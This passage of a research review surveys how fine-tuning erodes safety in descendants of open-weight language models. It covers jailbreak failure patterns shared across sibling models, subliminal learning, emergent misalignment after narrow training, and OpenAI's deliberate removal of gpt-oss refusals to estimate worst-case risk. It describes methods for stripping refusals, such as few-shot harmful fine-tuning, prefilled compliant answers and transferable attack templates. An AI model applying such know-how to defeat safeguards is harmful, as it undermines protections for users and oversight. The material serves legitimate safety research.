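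Guo and colleagues disagree that the choice of examples matters much. In their experiments, the 100 examples that conflicted most with safety, the 100 that conflicted least and 100 random ones all damaged it to a similar degree. Springer and colleagues' table may help to explain this. The chosen Alpaca examples harmed Llama far more than random ones did (3.70 compared with 1.76), but harmed Qwen only somewhat more (3.68 compared with 2.92). If a model's refusals are weak enough, almost any data will break them, so ranking the examples is of little use for predicting harm.

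#### Forecasts made before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether anyone can predict misbehaviour. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to check for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. The forecaster estimated the probability that a given failure would increase noticeably. For the final test, they held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets.

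Their best method has a language model read the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how common each failure is and how often the starting model already shows it. Given one case where a failure increased and one where it didn't, the method gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best language model they asked directly was right 65% of the time.

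The dataset influenced the outcome more than the model or the type of failure did, and the starting model's own failure rate predicted the outcome only weakly. These results suggest that developers would have difficulty forecasting descendants' failures from tests on the starting model, although answers to multiple-choice questions are only a rough proxy for how a model behaves in conversation.

### Measuring the finished model

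After fine-tuning a model, researchers can look for internal changes that accompany a loss of safety. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples and tracked the activation directions involved in refusals. These directions drifted steadily from where they started as attacks succeeded more often.

Comparing different models by their drift is less reliable. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three *guard models*, which screen requests before another model sees them. They trained the models on 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and measured how far the activations moved along the directions that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also calculated a separation score, the distance between the two groups of activations divided by their spread.

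| Guard model | Activation drift | Refusals before | Refusals after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 48.6 | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.0 | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 17.2 | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 |

WildGuard drifted least but lost most of its refusals, while Llama Guard drifted almost as far as Granite Guardian and refused slightly more often than before. Separation also fails as a predictor, because WildGuard's separation improved as its refusals collapsed. Hossain and colleagues nevertheless conclude that separation predicts safety better than drift does.

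The behavioural figures are weak evidence. They come from a keyword search of answers to 20 harmful prompts, on which WildGuard went from seven refusals to one. The search couldn't classify 90% of the original Llama Guard's answers. On four larger benchmarks judged by another model, the success rate of attacks on WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, a much milder decline in safety. Granite Guardian's separation of exactly zero may mean that fine-tuning broke the model altogether.

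#### How much of the original geometry survives

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss landscape for harmful content barely changes during fine-tuning, even though the model's refusals change. It compares each model's loss on 330 harmful examples before and after training on Dolly. The correlation between the before and after losses was above 0.99 for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and just under 0.8 for Mistral and Gemma 2. For ordinary instructions, the correlations ranged from about zero to 0.55.

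The paper also maps the loss of Llama-3-8B over a small grid along two directions. The pattern of curvature for harmful content differed by 1.5% after fine-tuning and by 12.8% after LoRA. For general text, the differences were 20% and 72%.

Safety still declined. After LoRA training on Dolly, harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from zero to more than 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. A correlation can fail to reflect this decline because it doesn't change when every loss shifts by the same amount. If the losses on three harmful answers fall from 8, 9 and 10 to 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, but each answer has become about 150 times as probable. The 330 examples are also instructions without answers, so the loss may largely reflect how well a model predicts the wording of harmful requests.

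The surviving structure may be more useful for repair than for forecasting. The paper's restoration method looks for a weight change that raises the loss on harmful content, and uses the curvature of the task loss to avoid damaging what the model has learned. It lowered the rate of harmful responses to 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.5% for Qwen and zero for Llama 2, with little effect on the fine-tuning task. But when attackers supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the restored Llama-3.1-8B still complied 63% of the time, compared with 78% before the repair and 47% for the original aligned model.

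### What each forecast requires

These methods differ in what someone must have before using them.

| Measurement | Starting model | Fine-tuning data | Finished descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the aligned checkpoint | Yes | No | No |
| Coupling strength γ | Yes | Yes | No |
| SQSD risk scores | Yes, or a similar model | Yes | No |
| Alignment forecasting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overlap Score | Yes | No | Yes |
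| Activation drift and separation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correlation of losses on harmful content | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer about to publish a model has only the information in the first column. Curvature is the only measurement that needs nothing else, and Guo and colleagues found that a checkpoint can look very flat and still be fragile. The developer could, however, download the most widely used datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, and estimate how much damage each is likely to do. This forecast would cover people who fine-tune on those datasets without meaning harm, but someone who wants an unsafe model could use the same risk scores to choose the most damaging examples.

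## Experiments on models that share a pretraining run

To measure how much a base model contributes to its descendants' safety, researchers need many base models that have been given the same safety training. Chang and colleagues assembled such a collection in 2026. They found that models from the same pretraining run fail on almost exactly the same jailbreaks if their safety training is also the same. When they changed the safety training, much of that overlap disappeared.

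### The 150 models

The experiments started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It covers 25 *data recipes*, which are ways of choosing, filtering and mixing pretraining text. Ai2 pretrained three one-billion-weight models on each recipe, for a total of 75 base models. The three models for each recipe had different seeds, which set both the starting weights and the order of the text.

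Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same safety training, using the public Tülu 3 method, which trains first on example answers and then on comparisons between answers. They trained two models from each base, changing only the order of the training examples. Two models from the same base are *siblings*.

They then sent each of the 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts and sampled 20 answers to every prompt. A model's *failure rate* on a prompt is the share of its 20 answers that aren't refusals. The model's 3,212 failure rates make up its *failure pattern*.

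#### Correcting for sampling noise

Even two identical models would show somewhat different failure patterns, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a model's failure rate on a prompt. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will often be 40% or 60%. This noise lowers the correlation between any two models' patterns.

To correct for it, Chang and colleagues measured how well each model's pattern agrees with itself. They split the 20 answers to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the failure rates from the two sets. If that correlation is h, a standard formula gives the reliability of the rates from all 20 answers:

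ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

The corrected correlation between models A and B is then

r(corrected) = r(measured) / √(ρA × ρB).

For example, if h is 0.90 for both models, each has a reliability of 1.80/1.90 = 0.947, and a measured correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.930/0.947 = 0.982.

The correction seems to work. When twelve of the models were retrained from the same bases, with the examples in the same order, the correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after.

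### Which jailbreaks work on a model

The correlations in this table are corrected, and each row averages over many pairs of models.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure patterns | Correlation without general effects | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

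Changing the pretraining run causes most of the drop, and changing the data as well adds little. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run. Even the least similar siblings had a correlation of 0.966, while the most similar models from separate runs of one recipe reached only 0.857.

Even unrelated models correlate at 0.779, because some prompts are harder to refuse than others for any model. The third column removes this general agreement. It uses 1,212 prompts that each combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 *attack templates*, texts written to get past refusals. For each model, the researchers estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. Suppose a model fails to refuse half the time overall, a template adds 20 points and a request subtracts 10. The expected failure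 rate is 60%, so if the actual rate is 90%, the extra 30 points come from that particular pairing of template and request. Siblings share nearly all of these leftover effects, far more than models from separate runs do.

The last column counts a jailbreak as reliable on a model if it works at least 90% of the time. A quarter of the jailbreaks that are reliable on one model fall below that threshold on its sibling, but some of these are near the threshold and cross it by chance. Complete reversals, where a prompt works at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other, occurred once in 240,825 comparisons between siblings and about once in 500 between separate runs of the same recipe.

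The ranking of attacks also depends on the pretraining run. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on its sibling in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from another run on the same data. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2% of the time on the sibling and 25% of the time on the model from another run.

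These differences matter less to someone who only wants jailbreaks that work, because a strong jailbreak tends to work on other models whether or not they share a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts' success rate fell by less than 1% on a model from the same run, and by only about 7% on a model from a different run on the same data.

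Those details are enough to identify a run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, then matched each of the other 75 models to the reference with the most similar failure pattern. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 random prompts, 98% were correct. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder, and the best match was right for 24 of 50 models.

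### Repeating a pretraining run

Siblings might agree because they share a seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. To check, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the bases twice more from its original seed. The weights differed slightly after the first training step, probably because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed was.

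After the same safety training, models from these three same-seed runs correlated at 0.844. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 between siblings, which share a pretraining run. Repeating the seed therefore raised the correlation by less than a fifth of the difference between those two figures.

They also pretrained two more models, each with the starting weights of one run and the text order of another. Pairs that shared only their starting weights correlated at 0.822, pairs that shared only the text order at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither at 0.823. Siblings agree because they come from the same finished set of weights. Neither the starting weights nor the text order comes close to explaining the agreement, though with four bases in the comparison, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

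This fits what Frankle and colleagues found in image classifiers, where copies that separated before any training ended with a barrier between them. But a late separation can matter too. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one run differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text, yet showed different refusal behavior after identical post-training.

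Chang and colleagues found similar evidence by accident in another model, OLMo 2 1B. To test their method, they tried to reproduce Ai2's safety training of the model, starting from the weights named on its model page. Their model's failures had a measured correlation of 0.811 with those of Ai2's version, compared with 0.933 between two models they had trained themselves. Ai2 had actually started from different weights. When Chang and colleagues used those weights, the correlation rose to 0.949.

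### What siblings share inside

The models' internal activations help explain the agreement. Chang and colleagues found each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. These directions were nearly the same in sibling models (average cosine 0.947) and almost perpendicular in models from separate pretraining runs (average cosine −0.021).

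Separate runs nevertheless seem to learn refusal in similar ways, though they represent it in different coordinates, much as they put their neurons in different orders. Removing a model's own refusal direction raised its failure rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94% on average. Removing its sibling's direction worked equally well, while removing a direction from another run had no effect. But when that direction was first rotated to fit the model's activations, removing it had 90% of the full effect on average.

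A single number measures how strongly a prompt activates the refusal direction, and this number differs between runs. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a model's number for each prompt with a rescaled number from a model of another run. This raised the similarity between the two models' failure patterns about halfway from the level seen between separate runs to the level seen between siblings, which are models from the same run. When the researchers assigned the same numbers to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike than before. Much of the difference between runs therefore lies in how strongly particular prompts activate the refusal direction.

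A developer would like to predict these reactions from the pretrained base, before any safety training. Chang and colleagues tried to use measurements on each run's base to predict the part of the failure pattern specific to that run. Their score was 0.014, with a margin of error that included zero. The base clearly affects which jailbreaks will work, but so far the only successful way to identify them is to safety-train the base and test the result.

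### How often the models fail

Two models with highly correlated failure patterns can still fail at different rates, so Chang and colleagues analysed each model's average failure rate separately. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. The data recipe may therefore have the most influence on how often jailbreaks work, even though it had little influence on which ones work.

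This ranking is uncertain. The margin of error for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. When a different judge scored the answers, the pretraining run accounted for 49% and the data for 23%.

Failure rates varied little, with standard deviations of 3.5 percentage points between data recipes, 2.7 between runs of one recipe and 2.1 between siblings. These imply that two models' failure rates typically differ by about 3 points if the models are siblings, 5 if they come from separate runs of the same recipe, and 7 if they come from different recipes. Testing a sibling instead of a model from a different recipe more than halves the error, but even the unrelated model would have given a fairly good forecast, because all 150 models had nearly identical safety training.

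Single models are also unreliable evidence about pretraining data. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons reversed the ranking given by the six-model averages.

### New safety data on the same bases

People who fine-tune a published base model don't all use the same safety data. Chang and colleagues tested the effect of changing it. They replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of training with an equal number from other public collections, keeping the number of refusals of harmful requests the same. Everything else stayed the same, including the other 755,338 examples.

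For the three base models pretrained on the main data recipe, the average failure rate fell from 49% to 25%. For two other recipes, it fell from 52% to 36% and from 52% to 38%. The researchers had expected the rate to rise. These drops are about two to three and a half times the typical difference between models pretrained on different data, so the base model alone would have been a poor predictor of the failure rate.

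The real improvement may be smaller. People who checked samples of the judge's reported failures agreed with about half of those across the 25 recipes and about three-quarters of those under the new safety data. Applying these shares to the main recipe's models gives a drop in failure rate from roughly 26% to 19%, but the samples were too small to determine its true size.

The failure patterns changed even more. For the main data recipe, the correlations were:

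| | Same safety data | Different safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.985 | 0.558 |
| Separate runs of the same data | 0.814 | 0.470 |

Chang and colleagues had predicted that two models from one run would correlate above 0.811 even with different safety data, but the correlation was only 0.558. They therefore limit their conclusion to models with the same post-training. Sharing a run still adds 0.088 to the correlation when the safety data differ, about half as much as when the data are the same.

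This result is the closest to the developer's problem, and it depends heavily on the type of jailbreak. On prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak, models from one run with different safety data correlated at only 0.390. Only the original safety data included training examples from that collection. On the 1,212 prompts built from attack templates, the correlation was 0.821, higher than the 0.773 for separate runs with the same safety data. The base's weaknesses may therefore persist mainly where later training doesn't address them directly. This comparison is post hoc and covers one data recipe, so it needs a separate test.

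When the researchers used every prompt, failure patterns still matched all twelve models trained on the new data to their own runs. But with 50 prompts, only 14% of the matches were correct, compared with 98% for siblings.

### Shared ancestry and shared basins

Chang and colleagues didn't measure any loss barriers, so their results are about shared ancestry, not shared basins. Siblings probably share a basin of language loss, since ordinary instruction training left most of Wang's models connected to their bases. Models from separate pretraining runs probably don't, judging by the high barriers Li and Shen found before matching. Siblings might agree because they lie in one basin, or because they inherited the same knowledge and internal directions from their base. The two explanations almost always lead to the same prediction in this experiment, so the correlations can't distinguish them.

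The models with new safety data give some evidence against the basin explanation. Two models from one base probably remain in its basin after similar amounts of training on different safety data, but their failure patterns correlate at only 0.558. The correlation is 0.814 for two models that had the same safety data but came from separate runs, and so are probably in different basins. If those guesses about the basins are right, sharing safety data makes two models fail on the same prompts more than sharing a basin does. The researchers have published the models' weights, so the guesses could be checked by measuring the loss barriers between models.

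#### Small models and near-copies

The models in this experiment are far more alike than the descendants of a published model. They were trained on the same examples and differed only in the order, while people who fine-tune a published model choose their own data and training methods. The correlation of 0.984 is therefore closer to a best case than to what we should expect for typical descendants.

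By contrast, Chang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a new fine-tuning seed changed BERT's individual answers more than a new pretraining seed did. That result may differ from theirs because fine-tuning BERT added a new output layer, while their safety training added no weights.

The largest models tested have only a billion weights. The gap between siblings and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion, which is too little evidence to say what happens in much larger models. Testing those would take a lot of computing. In another project, each pretraining run of a 7-billion-weight model took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours. The experiments also used only one method of safety training, which did not include the reinforcement learning that many developers now use.

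The judge is another weakness, because it often misclassifies refusals as compliance. In a sample from the 150 models, it labelled 55% of answers as failures, while human readers labelled 30% as failures. Siblings write very similar answers, so if the judge makes the same mistake on both, they will seem to agree more than they do. The researchers checked this with the 1,200 answers they had labelled by hand. Before correction for noise, siblings' correlation exceeded that of separate runs by 0.203 with the judge's labels and by 0.156 with the human labels, so the judge may exaggerate the difference but doesn't account for all of it.

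Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied more widely used models in *One Leak Away* and found that jailbreaks developed on a released model work better on its descendants than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models do. They call the released models "pretrained", but these are aligned checkpoints, so the finding doesn't show what a pretrained base passes on. Some jailbreaks may not carry over, since even small random changes to a model's weights can stop one from working.

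### Subliminal learning

A shared base can also let one model pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one of their experiments, in which they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered as an enthusiastic cat lover.

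Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model. It requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the student can learn a trait from tiny shifts in the teacher's output only if both models have the same internal connections between the trait and those shifts. Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal, so the students aren't learning the trait from the meaning of the text.

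A simpler experiment with image classifiers makes the role of shared starting weights clearer. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a teacher and a student begin with identical weights. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, but it also has extra "ghost" outputs that its training loss leaves out. The student learns to reproduce only the ghost outputs, on images of random noise. It gains some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits, even though it is never trained on digit images, labels or the teacher's digit predictions.

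#### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student both start at θ₀, and training moves the teacher by a small amount δ. Let J be the matrix of slopes that gives the change in the visible outputs for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

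Δ = ηJᵀJδ.

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

δ·Δ = η‖Jδ‖².

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the visible outputs. So the student's first step goes partly in the teacher's direction, even if the training examples are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at 0. Its visible output is x + y, and y alone controls its fondness for cats. Training moves the teacher to (0, 1), so its visible output is 1. A student that starts at (0, 0) and learns to output 1 changes both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5), with half of the teacher's fondness for cats. The same training would take a student from another base, whose visible output is x − y, to (0.5, −0.5), and its fondness for cats would decrease.

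The theorem covers only the student's first step, after a small change in the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that over many steps, the student can learn to match the teacher's outputs while moving in directions unrelated to the trait. If the teacher has moved far from the shared start, the student may acquire a smaller fraction of what the teacher learned. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the cat experiment, because that teacher got its trait from a prompt and its weights never changed.

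#### Later tests

The effect in language models depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Students acquired the teacher's preference when they were trained with LoRA and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference in any of the three models. Plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, also did not transfer it, even though the students learned the data about equally well.

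The theorem's first-step argument also applies to full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, so a shared starting point isn't enough for a noticeable effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that the teacher's data pushes only weakly towards the trait, and other changes could easily outweigh that push. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that the strength of the effect also varies widely between animals.

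Many people fine-tune with LoRA and Adam, often on text written by another model. If that model comes from the same base, its traits could spread to the new descendant even after someone has removed every example that mentions them. Tests on the base wouldn't reveal this risk, because the base may never have had those traits. A developer would have to know which model wrote the training data to trace them.

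## How far descendants diverge

The descendants of a published model can differ from each other far more than the 150 models that Chang and colleagues compared did. Researchers can study this spread by making descendants or by testing ones that others have released.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. Both models gave more harmful answers afterwards, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. The same paper reports that when Lermen and Rogers-Smith trained Llama 2 and Mixtral chat models on harmful examples, the models' refusal rate on unsafe test instructions fell from 100% to about 1%. So the fine-tuning data alone can determine whether a chat model's descendant becomes a little less safe or loses almost all its refusals.

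### Repeating the same fine-tuning

The five-seed comparison described earlier, from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. Its harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. The widest gap between seeds was from 0.73 to 0.82.

Some of that gap comes from random sampling of the models' answers, not from training. Five tests of a single fine-tuned model gave different scores, which varied more than those from repeated tests of the original model. When the researchers turned sampling off, leaving the seed as the only possible source of variation, the scores still varied somewhat. The order of the safety-training examples also somewhat affected how often Chang and colleagues' models failed.

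Whether the training material was new to the model mattered more. When Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, it was much less harmful than when it was fine-tuned on the original answers. After one pass through the Dolly questions with its own answers, it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. This makes sense because a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them should change its weights very little.

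It isn't clear whether these experiments started from instruction-tuned or pretrained models. The paper describes Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the pretrained versions. If the experiments used the pretrained versions, harmfulness probably rose because the models learned to follow instructions, and the results don't show how well refusals survive fine-tuning.

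By contrast, GPT-4o-mini's harmfulness score fell when the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, which a company can't do for weights it has published.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on harmful data can change a model's behavior far beyond the topic the data covers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model to write insecure code, and it began giving misaligned answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this emergent misalignment appears across model families, sizes and training methods. A rank-one LoRA update, the smallest possible, is enough to cause it. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects.

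*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models that had learned misaligned behaviour, one each from data about medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times. The medicine model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the finance model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%.

Training data with no malicious content can have a similar but weaker effect. *Position* (2026) describes one model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. Misaligned answers made up 5.9% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.5% of the second's, slightly more than the 4.0% that other researchers had reported for a model trained on misaligned code.

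Each study used its own prompts and scoring method, so these figures aren't a ranking of datasets. The preference experiment used only eight prompts and excluded incoherent answers, which made up 282 of the first model's 1,200.

A finished model's score may also reflect bad answers that the starting model already gave, or that are close to the training topic. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore introduces a benchmark that measures the change from the starting model in eight kinds of misbehaviour. It also pairs each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

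#### What the starting model contributes

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that narrow training removes some of the alignment training and exposes the pretrained model's behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tests a version of this idea on 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. For each question, it compares the harmlessness of the fine-tuned models' answers with that of the pretrained model's answers.

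On 1,414 everyday questions and 320 harmful ones, the fine-tuned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 with the pretrained model's, so the pretrained model's scores would account for only about 9% of the variation between questions. Most of the fine-tuned models also had clearly different typical scores from the pretrained model. Fine-tuning had therefore done more than return them to their pretrained state.

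The activations that each question produced in the starting model were better predictors of how harmless the answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning. They accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions, whether they came from the pretrained base or the instruct model.

The predictions are of limited use to a developer because making them requires at least one finished descendant: the researchers fitted them to scores from models they had already fine-tuned. Almost any model also gives harmful answers to some questions, and the activations may mostly identify those questions. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict only the part of the failure pattern that was specific to one pretraining run, the pretrained base had almost no predictive value.

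The fine-tuning data also had a strong effect. The researchers built two datasets from chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

In most of their comparisons, misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as training loss fell. Plotted against training loss, the change looks more gradual than sudden. These comparisons don't show what happens in weight space between the original and fine-tuned models. The closest evidence on that comes from Chen and colleagues, who moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B towards those of a version trained on insecure code and found that refusals failed while general abilities held up.

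Models misaligned by different data may change in much the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* compared three such models, fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data. It paired misaligned answers written by the medical model with aligned ones, then used the difference in log-likelihood to measure how far fine-tuning had shifted each model towards the misaligned answers. On ten pairs set aside for validation, the finance and sports models had shifted as far as the medical model, with averages of 0.296 for finance and 0.290 for both sports and medical. Ten pairs are very few, but the agreement suggests that studying one misaligned descendant may teach a developer something about others.

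### Training the worst descendant on purpose

A developer can also try to make the most dangerous descendant before anyone else does. The UK AI Security Institute argues that auditors can't assess the risks from later modification by testing a model's inputs and outputs. Full access to the weights lets them estimate the worst case more rigorously.

In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of releasing them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

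The refusals were easy to remove. The modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On one set of long biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The released model's score was therefore a poor guide to how its descendant would perform.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, the starting model was a good guide to its descendants. It never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and further training raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, possibly by chance. Without hints, no model in the comparison could complete the exercises on simulated computer networks. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in using tools and carrying out long tasks, which left little for a short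 period of further training to add.

These two results suggest that a developer can forecast a descendant's abilities more easily than its refusals. Fine-tuning on a few examples can remove refusals, and Peng and colleagues did it with ten, but a new ability usually takes more training. However, the developer has to get past a model's refusals before measuring what it can do.

Wallace and colleagues also looked for an effect of the pretraining data. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before pretraining gpt-oss, but not before pretraining o4-mini. After refusals were removed from both models, they did about equally well in biology, as they did in general tests. Halving the datasets evidently made little difference, though this doesn't show what removing them entirely would do.

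On average, the modified gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be under its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers accepted this conclusion. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably understates how dangerous those models could become. The comparison also uses models from mid-2025, and Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues.

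METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published the thresholds for "High" risk. Without them, outsiders can't tell how far below "High" the modified model was. The review was also narrow because OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR about attackers with more resources than the study assumed.

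#### Why the search gives a lower bound

Let M be a score for how harmful a model is, and let a(θ) be the model that an attack a produces from the starting weights θ. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines the worst case as a maximum over every attack within a budget B and every format of test question. Leaving out the formats, this is

worst case = max of M(a(θ)), over every attack a within B.

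A developer can try only some of these attacks, a₁ to aₙ. The result is

max of M(a₁(θ)), …, M(aₙ(θ)) ≤ worst case.

Suppose five attempts score 31, 40, 44, 47 and 52. The worst case is then at least 52, but it could be 53 or 95. More attempts can raise this lower bound but can't establish an upper bound.

Even the lower bound depends on accurate scores. The highest of many noisy scores is often high partly by chance, and some of Wallace and colleagues' measurements had margins of error several percentage points wide.

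They list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training dataset was fairly small and left out some skills, and their tools were simple. They also didn't try further pretraining, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker may also train for longer, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning wear away under continued training.

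After the weights are public, people outside OpenAI's control also continue the search for the worst case, and each version they make is another attempt to find it. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed have appeared since the model's release.

### What people actually publish

Nobody knows how safe the average published descendant is. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, offer some of the best evidence so far. They began by counting the descendants of small language models on Hugging Face in January 2026. These are some of the counts:

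| Starting model | Fine-tuned models | Adapters | Merges | Quantizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 845 | 617 | 25 | 230 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 608 | 173 | 14 | 235 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 362 | 47 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 234 | 10 | 2 | 26 |
| LFM2-1.2B | 55 | 7 | 3 | 27 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The adapters here include LoRA corrections, which people publish separately from the model. Most descendants come from a few starting models. OLMo-2-1B, whose safety training Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce, has only six fine-tuned versions, so the models that are easiest to study aren't necessarily the ones people build on.

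#### How the researchers chose the models

Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 descendants of the first four models in the table. They kept about 1,300 whose web pages used words connected with fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model check whether each page explained the task, training method, dataset and safety measures. Only 147 pages mentioned safety. They then hand-picked a varied set from the better-documented models and kept two families for the main tests. This left eight models to compare with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four to compare with Qwen3-1.7B.

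This sample is biased in at least two ways. Careful developers are probably more likely to document their work, so the sampled models may be safer than the average descendant. But the researchers deliberately included models whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful answers, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. They say that their averages don't estimate the average for all published models.

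#### Refusal directions and measured safety

The researchers scored every model on five collections of harmful requests. The safety score is 100 minus the average attack success rate. They also found each model's refusal direction in a middle layer and computed its cosine similarity with the instruct model's. The table's weight change is the relative change in one weight matrix in that layer.

| Model | Main purpose | Weight change | Refusal-direction similarity | Change in safety score |
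|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (safety score 55.8)** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | pretrained base | 18.3% | 0.40 | −17.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | conversation | 18.3% | 0.18 | −14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | calling software functions | 1.3% | 0.88 | −5.7 |
| code-instruct | writing code | 18.3% | 0.41 | −3.1 |
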